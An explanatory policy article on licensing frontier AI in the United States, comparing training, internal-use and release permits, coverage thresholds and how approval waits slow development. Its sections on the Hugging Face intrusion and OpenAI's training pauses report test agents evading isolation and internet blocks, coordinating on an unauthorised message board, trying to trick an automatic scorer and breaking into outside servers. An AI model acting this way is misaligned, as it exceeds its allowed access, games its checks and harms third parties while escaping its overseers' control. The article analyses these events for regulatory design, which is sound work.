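# Licensing frontier AI development in the United States as a way of slowing it

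## What it means to license AI development

A licensing regime for AI is a law that forbids companies to train, use or release an advanced AI model until a public authority approves. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already work under similar rules. The United States does not yet have a general licensing requirement for AI developers, but members of Congress, policy researchers and a few heads of AI companies have proposed one, mostly citing safety. Such a rule can slow AI development without anyone ordering a pause, because a developer that must wait for officials to review its evidence will usually train, use or release a model later than it otherwise would.

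The proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but there is no settled definition of where the frontier begins. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Policymakers have since turned to criteria that are easier to measure. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would use dollar thresholds instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's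 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a powerful new model that had no sales yet, even if its training cost exceeded the threshold.

### How a company makes a frontier model

AI development starts with training. The developer runs a very large body of text and other data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This can take several months. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as regulators approve aircraft, put the cost of training the most capable models of that year at over a hundred million dollars each. The finished weights amount to a single computer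 file, so a thief who copies it has the model without paying to train it.

Further training teaches the raw model to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. During and after this training, developers test the model, sometimes using copies saved partway through a run. They look for dangerous capabilities and check how reliably the model does what its users intend. Staff often put the model to work inside the company before any customer sees it, and this "internal use" may continue after release. Release can mean a public chatbot, paid access for other companies' software, or publication of the weights for anyone to download. Developers then update the model after release. A law could require permission at any of these points, and its effects depend heavily on which one lawmakers choose.

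### May the developer proceed if the authority says nothing?

A licence is one of several kinds of rule that involve a public authority in a developer's plans, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose an invented company, Corvane, has trained and tested a model and wants to release it on 1 June. On 1 May it sends the authority whatever the law asks for, but the authority never replies. Whether Corvane may release the model depends on which kind of rule applies.

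| Rule | What it demands | Corvane on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company enters itself or its model on an official list | Releases |
| Audit duty | An independent auditor checks the company against a standard and reports | Releases, if the auditor has finished any check due before release |
| Notice period | The company tells the authority, or gives it access, a fixed time before release; the authority cannot refuse | Releases, if the time has run out |
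| Blocking order | Nothing in advance; the authority may order a lawful activity to stop | Releases, and carries on until an order comes |
| Prior approval | The activity may not begin until the authority has said yes | Waits |
| Licence | The activity is unlawful without permission from a public authority | Waits, unless a licence it already holds covers the release |

The rules that let Corvane go ahead can still delay it. An audit takes as long as the auditor needs, and a 30-day notice period adds up to 30 days. But Corvane can plan for these delays and start early. It can't do that when an authority must approve the release and has no deadline, because a shortage of reviewers then holds up the release just as a refusal would.

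Prior approval and licensing overlap. Prior approval means that an activity can't begin until the authority has approved it. A licence is a permission that the holder keeps, usually on conditions, and that the authority can take away, as European supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorisation. A rule's name is a poor guide to which kind of rule it is. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register" with the government, but this involves more than being added to a list. Registrants also have to carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues count the programme among the cases where the law requires approval during development.

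Some bills only partly require prior approval. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government misses its deadline, however, the developer may go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lawyers would call this the default rule, which settles what happens when the authority does not decide in time. Under this rule, Corvane could release its model by about the start of July if it had received no answer. If the rule instead barred release until the government answered, the bill would require prior approval with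 no upper limit on the wait.

It is harder to say whether blocking orders count as licensing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also worked on a power to block unsafe models. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force a recall controls release decisions anyway and is "an approval regulator in all but name". This is partly right, since a company that fears a recall may well consult the regulator first, but it goes too far as an account of delay. Under a blocking order, the model stays on sale until officials find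 the danger and act on it, whereas under prior approval they can hold the model back by doing nothing.

### Licensing a model, a developer or a computing site

A law must also specify what it licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately certifies each new type of aircraft and the factories that build it, while banking regulators license the firm.

A licence for a model works like the aircraft certificate. The developer has to apply again, and wait for approval, for each new model and perhaps after each substantial modification. This is the most demanding arrangement for a company that releases several models a year.

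Licensing a developer puts most of the waiting at the start. The National AI Charter Act, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal that she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and seek reapproval every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the framework also requires federal approval of high-risk systems before release, so it would license both the company and some of its models. It does not define "AI company". A charter alone would probably burden newcomers most, because a developer that already had one could release models for a decade without seeking further approval.

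A computing site licence would apply to the data centre. The operator might have to meet conditions on physical security, or on monitoring large training runs, before any developer could train a frontier model there. The closest existing parallel is the FAA's factory certificate. *Certified Safe* borrows principles from that certificate, but the permissions the paper sets out apply to the model. A site licence would slow development mainly by limiting the amount of approved computing power, and would not limit how many models a developer could train at a licensed site.

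### Slowing down without declaring a pause

A de facto slowdown happens when a rule with some other stated purpose slows development. If Corvane waits until October for an answer about safety, its model comes out four months late even though no one ordered a pause.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, openly aims to slow AI development. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. The pause would start and end at the same time for all covered developers, whereas licensing delays each applicant separately, for a time that depends on how strong the evidence is and how long the reviewers take.

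The people who designed licensing schemes for safety have mostly treated this delay as a drawback. *Certified Safe* lists the burden of regulation among its five major challenges and recommends that agencies and companies research ways to reduce it. Anderljung and colleagues worried that heavy rules would hold back research on making AI reliable, and so worsen the danger the rules were meant to reduce. Someone who wants licensing because it is slow could back the same bill but disagree with them about details such as funding for more reviewers, which would improve the scheme as a safety measure but shorten the delay.

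### Where the idea came from

The comparison with drug approval dates back to at least 2017, when Andrew Tutt published the law-review article *An FDA for Algorithms*, named after the Food and Drug Administration. Proposals to license the most powerful general-purpose models took shape in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework that September.

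*Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same year, was the most careful early statement of the idea. Its many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not mean agreeing with every claim. The paper proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and some means of making developers comply. It described three means of compliance, from weakest to strongest: voluntary certification, an authority able to fine companies that broke the standards, and a licence requirement for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation looked inadequate. They thought a licence could well be excessive for the models of 2023. They also wanted the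 groundwork done early, above all better tests and regulators with enough expertise to avoid depending on the companies they regulate.

The present dispute is partly about whether AI has since met their condition. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agent was running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

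By 2024 the discussion had moved on to procedure. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Under its proposal, a developer planning a training run above a large threshold of computing power applies for a Training Authorization, stating the timetable, expected capabilities and security measures. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes an itemized list of requirements for it, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The experiments take place after training, and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions of lawful release. *Certified Safe* identifies the list of requirements as the weak point, because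 nobody yet knows how to write a complete one or how to prove that a model meets each item.

Later proposals take different approaches. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would authorise each use of a system separately, based on where it would operate and for what purpose. This would require many more decisions, although the paper aims to make them machine-readable. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts with contracts that bind AI laboratories to stop at agreed points. It acknowledges that a laboratory required to halt years of work could withdraw or move abroad, and concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation, including licensing.

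### US law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US statute appears to make a licence a general condition of training, using or releasing a frontier model. State laws mostly require developers to disclose and report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety test results and protects whistleblowers, and two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September outline a system of independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which also imposes safety and reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal review of new models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers developers a way to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners,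 and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Six companies that signed a separate White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department required an export licence for certain Anthropic models, a much narrower measure than a general licence to develop AI. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,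 Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bills still under revision, including the FRONTIER Act.

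## Which activity needs permission: training, internal use or release

A law can require permission before a developer trains a model, before its own staff use it, or before anyone outside the company can. Requiring permission earlier can prevent more kinds of harm, but reviewers have less evidence to judge by, and before training they have no model to test. Several of the American bills require permission only at release, when the evidence is best.

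### Permission to release

When a developer applies to release a model, officials can test the model itself. *Certified Safe* would give them complete access, including the weights, so they could rerun any of the developer's experiments. They would also know the product and its intended customers. An authority could use that evidence to block the release of a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, or to require better safeguards first.

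Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide this stage into two approvals, one for publishing the weights and one for offering access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The division is sensible because officials who wrongly approve API access can order the developer to switch it off, but nobody can recall the copies of weights that were wrongly approved for publication.

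A release review also goes out of date. Existing models immediately became more capable when researchers found that they solve more problems if told to reason step by step. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the developer and the regulator repeat their tests from time to time after release.

A release licence, however, does not control what happens before the developer applies. A thief can copy the weights on the day training ends. Staff can run the model for months on the company's own computers, and a release review would come too late to prevent any damage it causes there. A release licence is also limited in how far it can slow AI development, because a developer waiting for an answer can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The wait therefore delays the product more than the research.

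### Permission for internal use

An authority that had to approve internal use could examine almost the same evidence about the model as at release. It would know less about how the model would be used, because research staff keep finding new uses for a model, while a product comes with a description. Requiring permission at this stage could stop a developer from giving an untested model access to its code, computers or the internet, and could limit the use of the model to build the next one. It would come too late to prevent theft or accidents during training.

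Existing law offers little guidance. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites legal work concluding that the European Union's AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that companies use internally, but finds that the duties remain undeveloped for models in operation. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give a National Security Agency centre access to a frontier model 21 days before the provider introduces it "into interstate or foreign commerce". That requirement may not cover a model used only inside the company that built it.

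Licensing is also harder to enforce for internal use than for release. *Certified Safe* classes unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, as a "deep" obstacle, meaning one that needs much more work before licensing can succeed. Customers notice a public release, but only employees see internal use, which is one reason the paper recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The boundary between testing and internal use is also unclear. To test a model, a developer has to run it on realistic tasks, often with the tools staff would give it in ordinary work. If the law required permission for this, the developer could not gather evidence for its application. But an exemption for testing would let a developer use the model extensively and call it testing.

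### Permission to train

The main argument for licensing training is that a model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research that found even large investments in security may not keep out the best-resourced attackers, such as foreign states. Staff could also leak the weights, and the model could do damage during training or early tests. Requiring permission to train is the only way for an authority to impose conditions, such as securing the building, before any of this can happen.

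The main objection to requiring permission for training is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Before a run, officials can check the planned computing power, the data, the design and the security of the site, but not whether the model will help someone build a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. An authority might therefore refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, with little evidence either way.

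Anderljung and colleagues respond to this uncertainty differently. Their definition includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because some precautions have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has them. This is a better reason to put conditions on training than to refuse permission for it. An authority can reasonably require strong security for a model that may turn out to be harmless, but it would struggle to defend a ban on the same grounds.

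The usual solution is to require permission in stages. The authority lets the developer begin, then decides again as evidence arrives. Mark and Scher point to nuclear power, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to run it.

### The checkpoints in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* develops this idea in the most detail. Each phase of a project ends at a "gate", where the regulator must agree before the project moves on. The developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process at this point, though officials may keep one in if it falls just short of that threshold or has an unusual design.

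For the remaining projects, a board of officials and independent experts examines the application for a Training Authorization. The board focuses on the developer's forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during the run, each with a tolerance range. The developer has to justify these forecasts, for instance from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. The forecasts determine how much protection the site and the run need, plus a margin in case the model turns out somewhat more capable. The developer has good reason to be accurate, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary security and forecasting too low risks a stoppage.

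Suppose Corvane, the invented company, forecasts that its model will solve 35 to 45 per cent of a set of hacking problems halfway through training. It tests a copy saved at that point, and the model solves 60 per cent. Corvane must revise its later forecasts and persuade the board that the surprise is no cause for serious concern. If the new forecasts are much higher, it must also strengthen its security. In extreme cases the board can halt the run. The paper gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training, when the developer expects it to improve a great deal more. The board may also halt a run if the developer would probably have been refused authorisation had it submitted the revised forecasts at the start.

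The developer next needs permission to release the final model. Once the developer hands it over, the regulator repeats a sample of the developer's safety tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones, and then decides whether to allow the release. If the developer alters the model at this point, it has to redo a large share of the tests. After release, inspectors can suspend or revoke the approval.

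This partly answers the objection, because permission to start training no longer depends on knowing how the model will turn out. It does depend on forecasts, though, and *Certified Safe* concedes that its forecasting methods may miss capabilities that emerge suddenly. A model could also become dangerous between two checkpoints. The paper says a first version of the regime might cover only release and add approval before training later, once models become more obvious targets for theft.

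### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, partly to work out which safeguards its models would need on release, and the safeguards during the test were weaker than those on its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

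METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. According to OpenAI, the agents gained high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents with the attack a day later.

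The problems began during training. OpenAI says that one agent first messaged others on 12 May and that the first unintended internet access occurred on 26 May. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs. METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June depends on what OpenAI reported.

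A release licence would not have applied, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, this is a reason not to require a licence only for release, since a developer could then run its most capable model internally without the protections required for the public version.

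A licence for internal use would have applied only if the law treated testing as use. OpenAI was running the kind of test that an authority would want before approving a release. A licensing regime would probably lead to more such tests, so it would need rules for conducting them safely.

A training licence would probably have covered the model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. But a law that counted only the computing power used in the runs of May and June might have missed it. Those runs were reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a score for success, and developers usually apply it to a model that has already had most of its training. *Certified Safe* counts all the computing power that goes into a model.

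Coverage alone would not have prevented the attack. The checkpoints compare test scores with forecasts, and agents can leave each other messages without changing their scores. Two conditions of a training licence look more useful: inspection of the isolated test environment and a duty to report when agents get out of it. *Certified Safe* provides for inspections during training, but discusses incident reports only for models already in use. It is hard to know whether an inspector would have recognised the importance of signs that OpenAI missed. Still, the intrusion is a reason to require permission before training starts and to set conditions for testing, because a licence required only once training ended would have come after the first escapes.

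### Which models the law covers

Whether a law requires permission for training, internal use or release, it needs a test for which models it covers. Suppose Corvane spends $3 million adapting a small, freely available model until it can break into ordinary company networks. Corvane also trains a very large translation model, using 3 × 10^26 operations, that can do nothing dangerous.

| Test for coverage | Cheap hacking model | Large translation model | Can officials apply it before training? |
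|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Not covered | Covered | Yes, from the developer's plans |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | Covered only if Corvane is large | Covered only if Corvane is large | Yes, from its accounts |
| Revenue from the model | Not covered until it sells | Not covered until it sells | No |
| Dangerous capability | Covered | Not covered | No, only as a forecast |

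Thresholds are usually set in computing power because officials can estimate it in advance and measure it afterwards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, uses such a threshold for mandatory testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the hacking model falls below that threshold. *Beyond Training* lists several ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, including adapting a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and notes that adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it originally.

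Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power each time it runs. *Beyond Training* found no regime with a threshold that counts this computing power. OpenAI reports that the agents behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort, so two runs of the same model, with the same training compute, could carry very different risks.

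A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, in two years it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slow rate and about 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast one. The authority would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its present level, or to less than a three-thousandth, to keep covering that capability. Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models, so more and more ordinary ones exceed the old threshold and need review. *Certified Safe* also lists this decay among the deep problems.

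The paper treated hiding a large training run as a smaller concern, because few data centres can handle one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives reason for more caution, because newer methods could let a developer spread a run over many smaller sites. It recommends registering groups of chips above a set computing speed or memory size.

Tests based on money are easy to audit but are a poor measure of danger. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, reports that the House's FRONTIER Act combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a category for large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A rich laboratory with no products would fall outside that category, however dangerous its models. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a Commerce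 Department official could raise all these thresholds by rule. Raising them would spare ordinary models and smaller companies, but covering the cheap hacking model would require a lower compute threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act's test of revenue from the model itself works even less well, since it would apparently not have covered the OpenAI research model, which had no customers.

Dangerous capability is the only test that sorts both of Corvane's models correctly. Warner's bill uses this test and covers models that perform, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board would work out how to measure this. But officials can't apply the test until there is something to measure, so it is a poor trigger for a training licence. A regime could use computing power to decide who needs permission to train,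 and capability to decide who needs permission to release. The translation model would then face a review before training but none before release. Corvane could still train the hacking model without permission, and the authority would learn of it only if Corvane tested it properly and reported the result.

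## How waiting for permission slows development

Licensing slows AI development if getting permission takes time, the developer can't make the same progress while waiting, and the developer can't avoid the rule. Each of these conditions can fail, as with Senator Warner's bill, which would give the National Security Agency 21 days of access before a release.

Getting permission adds no delay if it overlaps with work the developer would have done anyway. Suppose Corvane spends the last 14 days before a release on its own safety tests. If it gives the agency access on the day those tests begin, Warner's 21-day rule delays the release by seven days. If the tests take a month, the rule causes no delay. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) suggests that developers build an access period into their pre-launch checks, and notes that release would not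 depend on the agency finishing its tests. But the bill does not settle whether a developer that alters the model during the 21 days must start the count again. If it must, Corvane would have to finish its tests and repairs before giving the agency access, and the rule would delay the release by the full 21 days.

Waiting for permission slows development only if the rule stops the work that produces better models. While officials examine a finished model, Corvane's researchers can plan the next one. If the rule covers only release, they can also start training it.

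Developers can afford to break a rule if the penalty is small enough. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, so a year of unlawful release could cost as little as $36.5 million, about a third of what it cost to train a leading model in 2024. According to the text on the U.S. Senate website, the bill also gives a violator seven days' notice before any enforcement action, and the violator can comply by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access. A developer could apparently release early, withdraw the model when the notice came, and pay nothing. Developers can also avoid a release rule lawfully by keeping the model inside the company.

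### The parts of the delay

An applicant can lose time preparing evidence, queuing, waiting for officials to review the application, and fixing a model they have refused. Some developers never start a project because they expect these delays.

Developers start preparing evidence long before any official deadline starts to run. Even for Warner's bill, which requires only access, King & Spalding expects companies to document why a model is or isn't covered and to arrange a secure transfer of the weights. A licence would also require the developer to show that the model is safe, and the tests for this may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal regulation for relying on methods that nobody has developed for its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits.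 If Congress required a licence before those methods existed, it would in effect suspend releases until someone developed them.

The queue lasts from the day Corvane applies until a reviewer is free. Corvane can do little to shorten it, because the wait depends on the authority's staff and on how many other companies have applied. The wait can grow very quickly once applications approach the number the staff can handle.

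Legislators usually limit the time for review, but they can later extend it. According to *Certified Safe*, the drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A deadline may also shorten the review without shortening the total delay, because officials who are running out of time can return an application as incomplete. The developer then spends the extra weeks preparing evidence again.

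Repairs are the hardest part to predict. After a refusal, Corvane has to find the fault, correct it, repeat its tests and apply again, perhaps rejoining the queue. Warner's bill would not force such repairs, because the agency's advice to developers would be voluntary. Under a licence, repairs could take longer than everything else combined, and some models might never pass. OpenAI made a similar decision about its own model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 after internal testing showed that the model did not meet safety standards, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

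A small company may be unable to pay its staff through a wait of unknown length, and an investor may prefer a product that needs no licence. Projects that never start for these reasons don't appear in an agency's statistics, because nobody files an application for them. Anderljung and colleagues weighed the danger of stifling innovation against the danger of regulators moving too slowly for the pace of AI progress. For someone who wants AI development to slow down, deterred projects could be the largest effect of licensing. They would also be the hardest to demonstrate, because a developer can abandon a project for many other reasons.

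### Late releases and slower progress

Waiting for permission can make every model late, but it slows progress from one model to the next only if the developer can't begin its next training run until the wait ends.

Suppose Corvane needs 180 days to produce each new generation of its model, and each generation then waits 45 days for permission. The table gives the day on which Corvane releases each model, counting from the day the first one is ready.

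| Model | No wait | Next training run starts after the wait | Next training run starts during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| 2 | Day 180 | Day 270 | Day 225 |
| 3 | Day 360 | Day 495 | Day 405 |
| 4 | Day 540 | Day 720 | Day 585 |
| 5 | Day 720 | Day 945 | Day 765 |

If Corvane has to wait 45 days before it starts the next run, a generation takes 225 days instead of 180, and the company works at 80 per cent of its former pace. The delays add up, so the fifth model is 225 days late. If Corvane can start the next run while it waits, its pace does not change and every model is 45 days late.

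Most real cases would fall between the two. If Corvane could use 30 of the 45 days for work that the next generation needs anyway, it would lose only 15 days per generation and keep 92 per cent of its pace.

A fixed wait also slows development more when generations are short. If Corvane needed a year for each generation, a 45-day wait before the next run would reduce its pace to 89 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If it needed three months, the same wait would reduce its pace to 67 per cent. One of the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested is to avoid large jumps in capability between generations. If an authority therefore made Corvane divide each six-month step into two three-month steps and wait 45 days after each, its pace would fall from 80 per cent to 67 per cent, even though each review took no longer.

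A licence to train is most likely to cause the accumulating delay, particularly if the authority won't consider a developer's next training run until it has ruled on the developer's last model. A release licence would normally cause the constant delay, but it might also slow progress indirectly, because a developer without a new product earns less money for its next training run and learns less from its users.

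### When staff use the model during the wait

A release licence might slow research even less if AI is speeding up research, because Corvane's engineers could use the new model throughout the 45-day wait. Corvane could also let them use some of the computers it had set aside for customers.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But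 Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If a model writes most of the code but researchers still spend their days choosing experiments and waiting for results, progress may speed up only a little. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap in the software industry generally, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

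Independent tests of AI on research itself have also had poor results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreted OpenAI's own scores on real research tasks as flat. Two case studies can't settle much, and the developers know more about their own work than outsiders do. Still, the evidence for a real gain in engineering is stronger than the evidence for a large gain in the overall pace of research.

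The size of that gain determines how much a licence for internal use would slow development. Suppose that Corvane's staff must wait *w* days before they may use the new model, and that the model, once in use, makes research *s* times as fast. If they carry on with the old model in the meantime, the next generation arrives later by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If a company must wait 45 days to use a new model internally, and the model would make research 20 per cent faster, the wait delays research by 7.5 days. The delay is 22.5 days if the model would double the speed of research, and 40.5 days if it would make research ten times as fast. A rule on internal use slows development more as AI becomes more useful to researchers. A rule that covers only release would not cause this delay, and the company's internal models would move further ahead of those the public can use.

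### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives a rough comparison for the waits in the Senate bills. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

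The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had evaded a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered much of the models' internal use as well as their training. The company set no end date and promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

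The waiting periods proposed in the Senate are longer than the two-week pause but could slow development less. Warner's 21 days would delay only the release. The 45 days in the illustration match a period in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which Warner introduced with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. If Corvane stopped all work on its next model for two weeks in every generation, its development would slow by 7 per cent. A 45-day wait for release would not slow it at all if the next training run continued during the wait. OpenAI's August pause probably slowed its development by less than 7 per cent, because it stopped only one kind of training.

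Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the pauses slowed progress. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it allowed the large run to start, but outsiders do not know when it would have released the model without a pause. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model a score of 167 on an index that combines many tests of ability, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is close to the rate of improvement over the previous year or so, but it is weak evidence about the August pause, since much of the work on Astra must have come earlier. The cancellation of Astra 6.1 is also weak evidence, because OpenAI attributed it to the model's test results. Any effect of the September pause would show up in later models, and even then would be hard to separate from the effects of new safeguards and ordinary technical problems.

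### Could approval speed up adoption?

Some supporters of regulation expect it to help the industry grow. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents basic safety expectations and accountability for high-risk uses as a way to build public confidence while responsible companies thrive. A hospital or bank that can't judge a model's safety might buy one that an authority has approved. The developer could then spend the extra revenue on training, and development might eventually go faster than it would have without the licence.

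Products that need strict approval can still be heavily used, as aviation shows. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But passengers may trust aircraft because so few crash, and certification would lead people to trust AI as much only if it made the models similarly reliable. A quick, undemanding review would barely delay developers, but it would also give customers little reason to trust the models.

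House Speaker Mike Johnson expects regulation to have the opposite effect. He told Fox Business Network in September that heavy regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China", The New Indian Express reported. Neither side has direct evidence about a licence for frontier models. The effect of a licence would depend heavily on why people resist AI now. Some communities resist it because they worry about the electricity, water and land that data centres use, and certifying that a model is safe would not address those concerns.

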